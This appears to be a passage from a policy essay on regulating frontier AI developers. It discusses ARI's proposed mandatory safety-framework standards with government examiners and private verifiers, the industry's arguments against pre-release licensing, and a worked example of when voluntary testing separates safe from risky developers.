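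ARI argues that letting companies define safety for themselves amounts to having no standards. Its plan would cover developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The government would set minimum standards for their safety frameworks in five areas, including weapons, hacking and loss of control. A developer would have to explain how it tests for each risk and why its tests are sufficient. Government examiners would check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough.

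Private verifiers could later take over some of the examinations. Once they did most of the work, the developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and a marked difference between two examinations would trigger a review. These safeguards resemble the changes that made auditors more truthful in Gujarat, although researchers there assigned every auditor at random.

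The plan also gives developers no protection from liability in return for compliance. A risky developer therefore gains no such protection by passing as safe, and a higher minimum can reduce the rent as in case C.

ARI's plan could eventually produce a minimum above the efficient level, although ARI doesn't propose one. The regulator could tighten the standards in each cycle but would not be allowed to lower the margin of safety. That restriction stops developers from abandoning their promises, but it also makes an excessive standard difficult to reverse. In case B, for example, the rent starts to rise again at 10 units, and once the minimum had passed that level, the regulator could not lower it back.

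Others want mandatory review but don't specify such a detailed system. ARI president Brad Carson called on Congress to make the order's protections mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* reports that Senator Josh Hawley supports the order's aims but thinks a voluntary framework is not enough. Hawley's bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal would create a Department of Energy programme to evaluate advanced systems.

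### The case against licensing

The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* reports that AI companies argued compulsory tests before release would slow American innovation, help Chinese competitors that face no such tests, and set a precedent for government control over releases. Whether a rule helps foreign competitors depends on where it applies. Europe can require the same tests of every company that sells there, so a European rule need not favour foreign firms within Europe, but a rule that bound only American developers could put them at a disadvantage everywhere.

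The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) questions whether the president has the legal authority to require tests, and recommends voluntary tests at an existing government centre. Taking part could help developers avoid a public backlash and perhaps stricter laws. However, a developer that opted out would also benefit if the others' cooperation prevented stricter laws.

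Opponents of licensing also have to account for the government's informal power over releases. ARI says that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria, although the executive order makes participation voluntary. If that is right, developers already face something like a licence without knowing what they must do to get it, and they could at least learn this from a published minimum.

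A voluntary scheme can separate safe developers from risky ones if joining costs risky developers more. Suppose a safe developer and a risky one would each gain $8 million in goodwill by joining and lose $5 million from delay. If the government's findings have no consequences, both gain $3 million overall by joining, so customers learn nothing from who joins. But if the tests have a 50% chance of exposing the risky system, and its developer must then spend $10 million on repairs, that developer expects to lose $2 million by joining and stays out. Customers can then learn something from who joined, but the government never gets to test the systems that most need it.
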